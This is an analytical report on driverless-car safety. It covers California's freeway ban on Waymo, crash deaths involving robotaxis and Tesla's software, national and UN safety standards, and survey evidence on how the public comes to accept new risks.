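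The danger the cars posed can explain the ban, even though Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. Crashes in American work zones killed close to 900 people in 2023, and a car that fails to recognise a closed lane may drive towards people on foot at freeway speed. The cars had also broken a clear traffic rule. The fault seems to have led to a ban because it recurred after a recall.

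Publicity is the weakest of the explanations. A clip of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo on Interstate 280 circulated widely before the order became public, and officials may well have seen it. But news of the order came out six days after it was issued. Officials who mainly wanted to calm the public would probably have announced the ban at once.

The ban does not show that the DMV wants zero risk either, since the DMV left Waymo on city streets, where its cars also crash, and is asking for reliable rather than perfect detection. But it has not said how many errors a reliable system may make. Waymo has published no analysis of its freeway miles, so nobody outside the company can say whether 11 entries is more or fewer than human drivers would have made. If one more entry after the next fix leads to another ban, the standard will in practice be close to zero risk.

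### Deaths that changed little

Late on 7 August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The crash began like the Cruise crash, in which a human driver also knocked a pedestrian into a driverless car. Although the victim fared worse this time, Waymo faced much milder consequences than Cruise had.

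By 15 August, California had approved a wider service area for Waymo around San Francisco and Los Angeles and new services in Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). In October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five markets (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

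California's approval is only indirect evidence, because officials there were not ruling on a Texas crash. Still, the difference in harm hardly explains why Cruise was treated differently. According to police, the Waymo played no active part in the Dallas death, whereas the Cruise car kept driving with a woman underneath it and officials believed the company had hidden that.

Supervised systems provide a stronger counterexample. In 2023 a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving software, which requires a driver to stay in control, hit and killed a 71-year-old woman on an Arizona freeway. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into the software, covering 58 reports of cars running traffic lights or driving into the wrong lane. Tesla settled a lawsuit by the woman's family in 2026, and drivers can still use the software on freeways. On 22 October 2026 a Tesla hit and killed a 71-year-old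 pedestrian crossing Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California, and the driver said he was using the software. Barmann (2026), in *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*, reports that the car braked and steered to avoid the pedestrian and that officers did not cite the driver at the scene. It is too early to know what will follow from that crash.

Within a month, a supervised system was involved in a death on a California freeway and stayed on the road, while driverless cars that had hurt nobody had to leave. These outcomes may be consistent. Drivers cover far more miles with Tesla's software than Waymo has covered on freeways, and one death is too little to estimate a rate from. California can also restrict Waymo's permit, while a Tesla owner needs only a driving licence. And police can hold the person at the wheel responsible, which turns attention away from the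 software. People in Awad and colleagues' experiments similarly blamed the human more when a human and a machine both made a mistake.

### Opinion after a crash

The best-known surveys of how a crash changes public opinion are by the American Automobile Association (AAA), a motorists' organisation. In late 2017, 63% of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. In April 2018, a few weeks after Herzberg's death, 73% did. The Uber crash in Tempe may not explain the whole rise. A Tesla on Autopilot crashed in California five days later, killing its driver, and the AAA's figure had been 78% in early 2017, before either crash.

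*Effects of the Autonomous Vehicle Crashes on Public Perception of the Technology* (Penmetsa et al., 2021) compared Twitter posts from before and after the same two crashes and found more negative posts afterwards. People who post about self-driving cars are not typical of the public, and a change in their posts in the days after a crash may not last.

Experiments can isolate how people react to a car being self-driving, though only with imaginary crashes. In *Machines versus Humans*, Liu, Du and Xu (2019) described crashes involving either a self-driving car or an ordinary one to 1,267 people across five experiments. Participants tended to judge the crash as more severe when the car was self-driving, whether the victim was injured or died, and even when someone else had caused it. The researchers attributed this to participants' existing negative feelings about self-driving cars. If they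 are right, people who already disliked the cars react most strongly to a crash.

Officials have sometimes been more lenient than the public says it would be. Most respondents to the British survey by Tennant and colleagues would let a regulator ban every vehicle of the same type while it investigated a collision. NHTSA left Waymo's cars on the road during both school bus investigations, although those concerned traffic violations, not collisions.

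None of these studies measured adoption. Ridership before and after an incident would be better evidence, but Waymo's total ridership grows whenever it opens in a new city, which could hide a fall in the city where the incident happened.

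## What level of safety do the rules require?

The main British, German, US and UN rules all allow driverless cars on the road even though they will sometimes crash. Most compare the car with a human driver, and the British and UN rules set the standard at a careful driver rather than an average one. Officials can still make a moderate standard much stricter when they decide on a company's permit.

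| Rule | What it requires of a driverless car | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | At least the safety of careful and competent human drivers | Act of 2024, with detailed principles still in draft |
| United Nations | No unreasonable risk, and at least the safety of a competent and careful human driver | Binding version not yet in force |
| Germany | Less harm than human driving | Advice from an ethics commission in 2017 |
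| United States (federal) | No defect that creates an unreasonable risk | General vehicle law since 1966 |

### Britain's careful and competent driver

Section 1 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally, but not perfectly. It defines "safely" as travelling to "an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" as travelling with "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction".

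The required level of safety depends largely on the *Statement of safety principles*, which the transport secretary must write. Under the Act, its two aims are that authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads should be safer with the vehicles than without them. A fleet could meet the first aim and miss the second. If cheap robotaxis led people to travel much further, like the commuter in the earlier example who moved out of town, deaths could rise even though each mile was safer.

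The benchmark came out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on legal reform. They consulted on three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

Waymo's American record shows how much these standards differ. Its driverless cars easily met the average-driver standard in the IIHS study, but the researchers thought the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes. Because of those crashes, the cars would probably fail the no-fault standard, which allows zero risk of crashes that the car causes. Applying the careful-driver standard would require either measuring how often careful drivers crash, which nobody has done, or judging the crashes one by one.

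Everyone who replied wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. Some thought all three standards were too low, according to the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales. The commissions concluded that the right level of safety depends on how much risk the public will accept, so ministers should choose it.

Ministers proposed the careful driver as the safety standard in 2022 and asked for views. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that, of the 66 responses officials could classify, 56% were in favour, 39% were against and 5% were neutral. None of the opponents thought the standard too strict. Among organisations, 73% were in favour, which implies that only about a third of individuals were. Those individuals were few and chose to respond, so their answers are weak evidence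 of public opinion.

### Why Britain did not ask for more

The government published its draft principles in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) says automated vehicles (AVs) may drive differently from people and bring new risks, so it would be "unrealistic to expect that AVs will have zero collisions".

The Act allows a standard higher than careful and competent driving, but the draft sets the minimum at that level. The department argues that this is better than average, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It adds that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure. A higher standard would also add British requirements to the international ones, which would delay the cars and the safety benefits the department expects from them.

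The lack of a definition is a weak reason, because "careful and competent" has no agreed definition either, and participants in the government's workshops found it ambiguous. The argument about delay is stronger, but the department doesn't estimate how long the delay would be or how many casualties it would cause.

Opinion was also divided in 2025, when the Department for Transport received 80 responses to an earlier call for evidence. Some respondents said that the careful-driver standard implied accepting today's casualties, or asked too little of machines that never get tired. They suggested alternatives such as requiring cars to be ten times safer than human drivers. Others warned that a higher standard would raise costs and discourage companies from entering the market. One worried that the cars would become so cautious that human drivers around them would drive more aggressively.

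The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK, an industry body for transport technology, supported the draft in its response. The final statement is due before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association, so the standard could still change.

### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the UN forum that writes international vehicle standards approved its first rules for fully automated driving. According to Connected Automated Driving's summary of the January draft, a driving system must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

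"Unreasonable risk" does not fix a level of safety by itself. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, defines it as a risk that society's moral ideas make unacceptable in a given context. This leaves the question to the public, much as the Law Commissions did. The required level of safety therefore depends mostly on the human benchmark, which is also loose. Proposed guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, treats the benchmark as a general concept. Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, and no method would be presumed better than the others. A British proposal of May 2026, also on GlobalAutoRegs, mentions two methods: comparing the system with a model of a reference driver, or checking the system's behaviour.

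The forum approved two versions with different legal force. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, and that those countries recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation, the version open to the United States, China and Canada, is only a template, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it.

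UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month, but the binding version has not taken effect. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations gave the member countries six months to object to it. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The template needed no such waiting period, and the forum established it in June.

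### Germany's positive balance of risks

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The second rule allows the state to license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. The same rule sets the long-term goal of preventing all harm. Under the third rule, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep automated cars off the road if the balance is positive.

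This is almost a pure status quo comparison, and it has the same weaknesses. One group can be worse off even when there is an overall benefit, as in this invented example of a city's yearly road deaths.

| People killed | With human drivers | With automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| In cars | 80 | 45 |
| Walking or cycling | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The cars save 30 lives on balance, but pedestrians and cyclists, who gain least from them, are in more danger than before. One of the ten principles in the British draft is that self-driving vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

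The commission's rules are advisory. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving lets driverless vehicles operate in approved areas if they can follow traffic rules, avoid or reduce harm, and stop safely on their own when something goes wrong. A human technical supervisor must be able to shut a vehicle down remotely.

### American defects and state permits

American carmakers certify that their cars meet federal standards and do not need the federal government's approval before selling them. NHTSA can order a recall if a car turns out to have a safety defect. The 1966 law behind this system aims to protect the public from "unreasonable risk". In a 1975 case about truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails in a significant number of vehicles in normal use, and that any more than a trivial number could be significant.

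Under defect law, a fleet with 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers can still have a defect if it keeps driving into closed lanes. Waymo's recalls concerned faults of this kind. For any particular fault, the law is therefore stricter than a comparison with human drivers. It is more lenient in one way, because a company doesn't have to prove anything about its overall crash rate before it starts operating.

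The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, NHTSA invited comments on the UN template in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), including on how the template might affect innovation. The agency also sought approval in 2026 to keep requiring companies to report crashes for another three years, with a lighter reporting burden.

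States decide whether automated cars may operate, and their requirements vary widely. Arizona asks a company to state in writing that its driverless cars obey traffic laws and can stop safely if the system fails. California requires permits and can suspend them immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to public safety, as it did with Cruise's permits in 2023.

### Turning a standard into a test

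Officials cannot directly measure whether a car is "as safe as a careful driver," so regulators are combining three kinds of evidence: how the car behaves, the company's case for its safety, and the car's record on the road.

The British draft describes careful driving through behaviours such as keeping control, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. Two government agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess learners. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a demanding benchmark, a driver good enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

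The draft assumes that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will be as safe as careful drivers. That inference is riskier for software than for people. An examiner can learn a lot about a person from a 40-minute driving test, because someone who handles one set of roadworks well will usually handle the next. An automated car might handle thousands of junctions perfectly and still fail to recognise a particular arrangement of cones.

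Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market. For example, a company might argue that its car will stay out of closed lanes because it recognises every approved type of sign and barrier, by day and by night, and stops if it is unsure. Its evidence would be simulations, track tests and supervised trips past real roadworks. An assessor would then look for gaps, such as a closure marked only by a parked truck.

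According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules rely more on safety cases, audits of the company's safety management and later monitoring than on tests with pass marks. Some British respondents disliked this approach because the company writes its own safety case, and they compared it unfavourably with how regulators treat new medicines.

**Monitoring in use.** Under the UN rules, companies must keep reporting how their cars perform, and the cars must store data for investigators. In Britain, the transport secretary must report on the whole fleet every year. Monitoring is the only one of the three methods that can show whether roads have become safer.

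The Department for Transport considered setting a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it. Small fleets would not produce enough data, police records are unreliable in some areas, and officials would learn whether a car met the target only after they had allowed it on the road.

In 2022, 1,711 people died on British roads over roughly 320 billion miles of traffic, or about 0.53 per 100 million miles. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, a fleet would have to drive about 560 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. This is about twice the distance needed in the United States, because British roads have about half as many deaths per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 26 years to cover it. Careful drivers presumably kill fewer people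 per mile than average ones, so showing that a fleet matched them would take even longer.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles suggested that manufacturers could aim for one death per 10 million hours of driving. At an average of 30 miles per hour, this is 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles, about a third of the American rate. A company would need 30 million hours of driving without a death to demonstrate this rate, so the figure can guide a design but cannot serve as a test for market entry. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for road safety, wanted EU targets to be stricter than the recent safety record of the same service in the same area.

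### Zero deaths as a goal

Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero in 1997, with the long-term goal that nobody should be killed or seriously injured on the roads. Under the policy, planners expect people to make mistakes and try to design roads on which those mistakes are not fatal. They therefore favour barriers between opposing lanes and speed limits of 30 kilometres per hour where cars mix with pedestrians.

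Sweden let people keep driving while it worked toward the goal, and it set interim targets. The first was at most 270 road deaths in 2007, but 471 people died that year. Sweden then set new targets and did more safety work. Annual road deaths fell from 541 in 1997 to 204 in 2020.

Aiming for zero road deaths is different from allowing driverless cars only if they cause none. Suppose 100 people a year die on a city's roads, and robotaxis take over a fifth of the driving at half the risk of human drivers. They would cause 10 deaths where human drivers caused 20, so the total would fall to 90. A city with a goal of zero deaths should therefore welcome robotaxis, but if it made zero deaths a condition of entry, it would refuse them and still have 100 deaths a year.

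Britain has a long-term goal for road safety and a modest test for allowing automated vehicles on the road. Its road safety strategy of January 2026 aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, on the principle that people will inevitably make mistakes but deaths can be prevented. The draft principles for automated vehicles, published five months later, accept that these vehicles will have collisions.

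### How permits can raise the standard

The two can become mixed up, as in London. A company needs a permit from the national government to run a driverless taxi service in England, and the government can grant one for London only if Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, consents. The government's *Automated passenger service permits* does not prescribe how local authorities should decide. The mayor has told TaxiPoint, a trade news site, that consent will depend on whether applications support the objectives of his Transport Strategy. TaxiPoint also reported that a TfL director told the London Assembly that any automated service must contribute to Vision Zero.

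TfL could interpret "contribute to Vision Zero" in two ways. It could ask whether the cars will reduce deaths, which is something like Germany's positive balance of risks. Or it could treat every possible injury as a reason to refuse them, which would make Vision Zero a condition of entry. The careful driver standard in national law would then matter little.

TfL has not had to choose yet. In April 2026 it said that no current automated vehicle met its standards for carrying paying passengers (Stonham, 2026, *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*). The permit route opened in May but was still unused in September (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). Uber and the British company Wayve had instead licensed their cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver.

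In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) called for TfL to have more power over these services. The committee cited the public's demand for "a higher reassurance of safety" and doubted that American results would hold on London's streets. The British draft supports that doubt, since under it any comparison with human drivers should use similar places and British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding.

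Strict safety demands explain only part of the delay. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, also blames infighting at TfL, technical problems and a power struggle in City Hall. The committee's other objections included lost jobs, congestion and cars that wheelchair users cannot board.

A standard can also become stricter after a company has its permit. In 2024 the Department for Transport described careful and competent driving as a level vehicles should never fall below, and said it would hold companies to it "in every scenario". Read literally, this is much harder to meet than the same standard applied to a fleet's average. A fleet could have far fewer crashes than careful drivers overall and still fail because it handles one type of roadworks worse than they do. The draft principles would also help the transport secretary judge individual collisions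 and decide on penalties. If officials ask after each crash whether a careful driver would have avoided it, every avoidable crash counts against the company, even if there are few.

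## How does a new risk become an ordinary one?

People seem to accept a risk as part of life when they use the technology themselves and can see what they gain from it. A low death toll does not seem to make a risk ordinary. Americans got used to cars during decades when car deaths rose almost every year, while many countries never got used to nuclear power, which kills far fewer people per unit of energy than coal. Driverless cars have only begun to go through this process. Most Americans are still uncomfortable with them, though support may be rising. People who have ridden in one are much more at ease, partly because nervous people avoid riding in them.

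Risk assimilation is the process by which people come to treat a new risk as an ordinary part of life. Researchers seldom use the term and instead write about familiarity (how well people know a hazard), habituation (a response that weakens with repeated exposure) or normalisation (people no longer notice that something departs from what they once expected). In survey research, "assimilation" means the pull of earlier questions on later answers, and a chapter of Bauer's *Resistance to New Technology* (1995) uses it that way.

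A risk is ordinary when people no longer ask whether to allow the activity at all, even if they don't approve of the risk. In YouGov's *Transportation* (2026), 75% of Americans call driving a car safe, yet participants in the 2013 risk study wanted cars to be much safer.

### What could make a risk ordinary

The most obvious explanation is repeated exposure without harm. Matthew Conde, an official of the motorists' organisation AAA in Idaho, says in AAA Oregon/Idaho's *For Many Americans, Concept of Self-Driving Is Cause for Concern* that his first ride in an automated car was exciting, but by the end felt like any other trip as a passenger. Bad habits can come to seem ordinary in the same way. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* cites research showing that drivers who take more risks are more likely to regard those risks as normal.

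Safe trips reassure people, but they are poor evidence of safety. A commuter who takes 500 five-mile robotaxi rides travels 2,500 miles. At the rate for human drivers in the IIHS study, 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, the chance of having no injury crash over that distance is 99.6%. With a driver ten times as dangerous, it would be 96%, so the commuter would almost certainly feel reassured in both cases.

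Visible benefits may matter more than exposure. *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, the 17-country survey about cars that drive themselves in certain conditions, found that people's intention to use one depended mainly on how useful and enjoyable they expected it to be, and on whether people who mattered to them approved. People also find a technology harder to give up once they have arranged their lives around it.

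Blame can move from a machine to its users. If people think the machine is safe when used carefully, they blame each accident on the person using it. In a 2024 Pew survey, 78% of Americans called phone use at the wheel a major problem in their area, and 63% said the same of speeding. The pollsters asked about drivers' habits rather than about cars, which suggests that people now see drivers as the cause of accidents.

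Institutions can also help make a new risk ordinary. Licences limit who may use the machine, and insurance lets people pay a regular premium instead of facing a possible ruinous loss.

### The car in the United States

In September 1899 an electric taxi in New York struck Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar. He died the next day, the first American known to have died after being hit by a car. The United States had about 8,000 cars in 1900 and about 23 million in 1930.

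The historian Peter Norton describes how this happened with cars in *Fighting Traffic* (2008). In the early 1920s, people still thought of city streets as places for walking and for children's games, and newspapers and courts usually blamed the motorist when a car hit someone. Most people killed by cars in cities were pedestrians, many of them children. Cities held safety parades and put up monuments to the dead children. In 1924 the *New York Times* ran the headline "Nation Roused Against Motor Killings".

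In 1923 more than 42,000 people in Cincinnati signed a petition for a local law requiring every car to have a governor, a device that would limit its speed to 25 miles per hour. Car dealers and motorists campaigned hard against the proposal, and voters rejected it by a wide margin in November. In Norton's account, the petition alarmed the car industry across the country because it treated the speed of the car itself as the danger.

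Motoring groups then promoted a different explanation of the deaths. They popularised the word "jaywalker" for people who crossed the street wherever they liked; "jay" was slang for an ignorant person from the country. Schools taught children to keep out of the road. The industry's trade association offered newspapers a free service that turned local accident reports into articles, which tended to blame the pedestrian. Los Angeles restricted where pedestrians could cross in 1925, and a federally sponsored model ordinance of 1928 spread similar rules to other cities. The remaining blame fell on a minority of reckless drivers.

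The federal death statistics show how dangerous the car was while this was going on.

| Year | Road deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1921 | about 13,000 | 24 | 12 |
| 1937 | about 38,000 | 14 | 29 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.1 | 11 |

Between 1921 and 1937 the car became ordinary, and an American's yearly chance of dying on the road more than doubled. Driving became safer per mile, but people drove so much more that the total number of deaths nearly tripled. At the 1921 death rate per mile, today's traffic would kill about 800,000 Americans a year.

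It is hard to say how much the industry's campaign contributed, because car ownership was growing quickly at the same time, and a pedestrian who buys a car has a new reason to see things as motorists do. Jaywalking laws were probably not essential, since the car also became ordinary in Great Britain, which never made jaywalking a general offence.

Blame can also move back to manufacturers. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965) accused them of selling dangerous designs, and a year later Congress passed the law under which the federal government still orders recalls.

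### Why nuclear power stayed unusual

Hannah Ritchie of the research site Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity. Her estimates for gas and coal are about 3 and 25, mostly from air pollution. The nuclear figure includes the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but she counts only a few hundred deaths from Chernobyl. With the 4,000 eventual radiation deaths that United Nations agencies estimated in 2005 for the groups most exposed at Chernobyl, the nuclear rate would be about 0.07, still about one-fortieth of the rate for gas.

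In 1978, Austrians voted not to open a nuclear reactor that their country had already built. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987, and Germany shut its last three in April 2023. People dread nuclear accidents more than car crashes, and Chernobyl and Fukushima confirmed their fears. But nuclear power also lacked most of what had helped people accept the car.

| Process | Cars by 1930 | Nuclear power |
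|---|---|---|
| Exposure without harm | One car for every five or so Americans | Few people ever enter a plant |
| Visible benefit | Private travel at any hour | The same electricity that coal or gas provides |
| Dependence | Homes and jobs spreading out along roads | Most countries could burn coal or gas instead |
| Blame on users | Jaywalkers and reckless drivers | No users to blame, only operators and designers |
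| Institutions | Ordinary liability insurance, compulsory in Massachusetts from 1927 | A legal cap on liability in the United States from 1957 |

Congress limited what a nuclear plant's owner would have to pay after an accident because private insurers would not cover the worst one. The limit may have worked against nuclear power, because it showed the public that this risk was out of the ordinary.

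Commercial aviation became ordinary without some of these processes. Passengers have no control, nobody blames them for a crash, and they dread flying far more than driving. But they use the planes themselves and arrive somewhere they wanted to go, so direct use and visible benefit are most likely what nuclear power lacks. France, which gets about two-thirds of its electricity from reactors, suggests that dependence on a technology helps as well. However, these are only a few technologies that differ in many ways, and none of this explains why American opinion of nuclear power has recovered. Gallup found 44% of Americans in favour in 2016 and 61% in 2025, although Americans had no more direct experience of reactors than before.

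### Ten years of surveys about driverless cars

A robotaxi passenger is more like an airline passenger than a neighbour of a nuclear plant, so the aviation case gives some reason to expect people will get used to driverless cars. AAA has asked American drivers since 2016 whether they would trust a self-driving car to drive them or be afraid to ride in one.

| AAA survey | Afraid | Would trust it | Unsure |
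|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | 19% | 4% |
| 2022 | 55% | 15% | about 30% |
| 2023 | 68% | 9% | about 23% |
| 2024 | 66% | 9% | about 25% |
| 2025 | 61% | 13% | about 26% |

In AAA's surveys, fear of self-driving cars looks lower in 2025 than in 2017, but trust is lower too. The share of people who were unsure rose from 4% (Automotive Fleet, *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars*, 2017) to about a quarter, which may mean that AAA changed how it asked the question. Fear has also jumped twice, after the crashes of early 2018 and in the 2023 survey (Carlist, *Self-Driving Technology Concerns On The Rise*).

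The improvement since then is small. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that fear fell from 66% to 61%, but that drop could be chance. The 2025 figures come from 888 people and have a margin of error of 4.4 points, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, and the margin for a change between two such surveys is about six points.

A longer study by AAA's research foundation, *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It found that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways and less comfortable with robotaxis and private driverless cars. Waymo opened its service to the public in several cities during those years, but this did not make drivers nationwide more comfortable with robotaxis.

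American attitudes toward driverless cars may have shifted in the past year. YouGov asked Americans many of the same questions in *Driverless Cars* (2025) and *Driverless Cars* (2026).

| Answer | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Support driverless taxis in own town | 24% | 31% |
| Oppose them | 58% | 51% |
| Expect widespread use to increase deaths and injuries | 42% | 34% |
| Expect it to decrease them | 16% | 21% |
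| Think a driverless car is safer to ride in than a car with an average driver | 7% | 7% |
| Say driverless taxis operate in own town | 12% | 19% |
| Have ridden in a driverless car | 3% | 4% |

Support rose by seven points, which is more than the margin of error for the change. The share who had taken a ride rose by only one point, so most of the new supporters cannot have changed their minds by riding. They may have seen the cars on their streets or heard about them from friends. Few had learned that the cars crash less, because 65% still thought an average person's car was safer to ride in. They were getting used to driverless cars without believing the cars were safer.

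Other surveys are mixed. *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) reports that in YouGov's tracking of company reputations that year, the public's impression of Waymo declined while more people would consider using it. Knowing more about self-driving cars evidently did not make people more confident in them. According to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* (2026), the market researcher J.D. Power found that 58% of Americans could correctly define full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, but its index of confidence in the technology stayed at 39 out of 100.

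### Riders and non-riders

The largest gap in any of these surveys is between people who have ridden in a driverless car and people who haven't. In Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026), 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of everyone else.

Self-selection could produce this gap even if riding changed nobody's mind, because people who are already comfortable are more likely to book a ride. Pew's numbers allow a rough test of how much of the gap it could explain. Riders are 5% of adults, and 40% of them are very comfortable, so very comfortable riders are 2% of all adults. Very comfortable non-riders are another 4.7%. That means about 30% of very comfortable adults have taken a ride, compared with about 3% of other adults.

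If riding had no effect on comfort, three in ten of the people who were comfortable beforehand must have ridden in a driverless car. But only about one American in five told YouGov that driverless taxis operated in their town. Selection could still explain the whole gap if enthusiasts are concentrated in places like San Francisco and Phoenix, or look for a ride when they travel. It seems more likely that riding also made some people more comfortable.

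The 5% figure is shaky. It corresponds to about 13 million adults, while Waymo, by far the largest American operator, had counted roughly 20 million rides in total by the beginning of 2026, many of them by regular customers. Some of the 13 million were passengers on someone else's booking or rode with another company, but others may have been thinking of a supervised system such as Tesla's. Batur and Pendyala (2026) surveyed 8,567 adults and found an even higher share, about 7%.

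Experience with driver aids raises the same problem. In an early AAA survey reported by Automotive Fleet, owners of cars with semi-automated features were 75% more likely than other drivers to trust the technology. AAA took this as a sign that gradual experience eases fear, but people who like such technology are also more likely to buy it. The 17-country survey measured experience with nine driver aids alongside people's expectations, and experience only weakly predicted their intentions.

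Most other evidence comes from people who had already chosen to ride or at least shown an interest. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, ten of them on automated vehicles, and found that people with earlier experience tend to be more accepting. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) asked travellers about driverless taxis already in full operation, and 66% agreed that the taxis were safe while 5% disagreed. *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) asked riders in interviews whether using the service had changed their view, but people's memories of what they used to think are unreliable, and the study did not interview people who had decided against a ride. A firmer test would offer free rides to people at random, including nervous ones, and compare them some months later with people who received no offer.

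### Cities with and without a service

Comparing whole cities avoids part of this problem, because a city's residents include the people who refuse to ride. Few places have had driverless taxis for longer or in greater numbers than San Francisco. Polls of voters there by GrowSF, a local political group, found support for the cars rising from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025. But the first poll was taken when Cruise's cars were regularly causing trouble, and Cruise had left by the second, so some of the rise may be relief that its cars were gone.

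In Los Angeles County, by contrast, only 5% of the 1,280 residents surveyed by the University of Southern California between February and May 2026 had recently used a driverless ride service. Most respondents doubted its safety, according to *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026). Waymo had been open to the public there for more than a year, though only in part of the county.

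Regional figures are no clearer. In the American West, which has the longest experience of robotaxis, 64% were worried about driverless cars in May 2026, compared with 74% in the Northeast. The West was also the least worried region in September 2025. Yet between the two polls, the share who were very worried fell from 34% to 22% in the West and rose from 30% to 44% in the Northeast. Each group had only about 200 to 280 people, so these changes may be partly noise.

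Living with driverless cars does not stop people from wanting rules for them. Four of the largest cities in Texas have driverless taxis, and Texans polled in June 2026 supported the technology but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability for companies (Ardary, *Poll*, 2026). Nationally, 71% of YouGov's respondents wanted more regulation.

YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that 73% of people in Britain were uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share of any country surveyed. At the time, paying passengers in Britain still had a human at the wheel. A similar share of Americans, 71%, told Pew they would be uncomfortable. Most Londoners are uncomfortable too, but YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that they tend to expect the cars to be as safe as human drivers one day.

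### Paid rides and dependence

Waymo reported about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 at the beginning of 2026. Weekly rides grew eightfold in less than two years, while national survey results changed only a little. Rides could grow this much without a large change in public opinion because Waymo needs very few people to fill its cars. Even if a different person had taken each of the 400,000 rides, only about one American adult in 670 would have ridden that week. The growth also depends on how many cars Waymo deploys and how many cities it enters, so it shows that enough people want rides but doesn't show that reluctant people are changing their minds.

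Blame for crashes involving supervised systems is already moving to users. *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a survey in which motorists' misuse of the technology and distraction by in-car features ranked as the biggest risks, ahead of mechanical problems. When a driverless car crashes, blame could fall on the people around it, as it fell on pedestrians in the 1920s, or stay with the company, as it does with an airline.

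The public hardly depends on driverless cars yet. Waymo's total driverless mileage by June 2026 was less than 0.01 per cent of what Americans drive in a year. Cincinnati's motorists fought the speed governor because it would have changed how they travelled every day, but when California closed its freeways to Waymo in November 2026, most passengers could take another car.

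## Is it a mistake to wait for near-perfect safety?

Waiting is a mistake if it keeps cars that are already safer than human drivers off the road for many years. A short delay is harder to condemn, because driverless cars still do so little driving that few people would die as a direct result. It could even save lives by preventing a crash that would turn the public against the cars. Some objections to allowing the cars early would stand even if doing so saved lives, because they concern who gets hurt and who decides.

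### Three entry rules

At a symposium in 2016, Mark Rosekind, then head of NHTSA, asked how many lives Americans might lose by waiting for perfect cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, of the research organisation RAND, tried to estimate the number in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared three rules for letting automated cars into the consumer market, which required the cars to be 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver.

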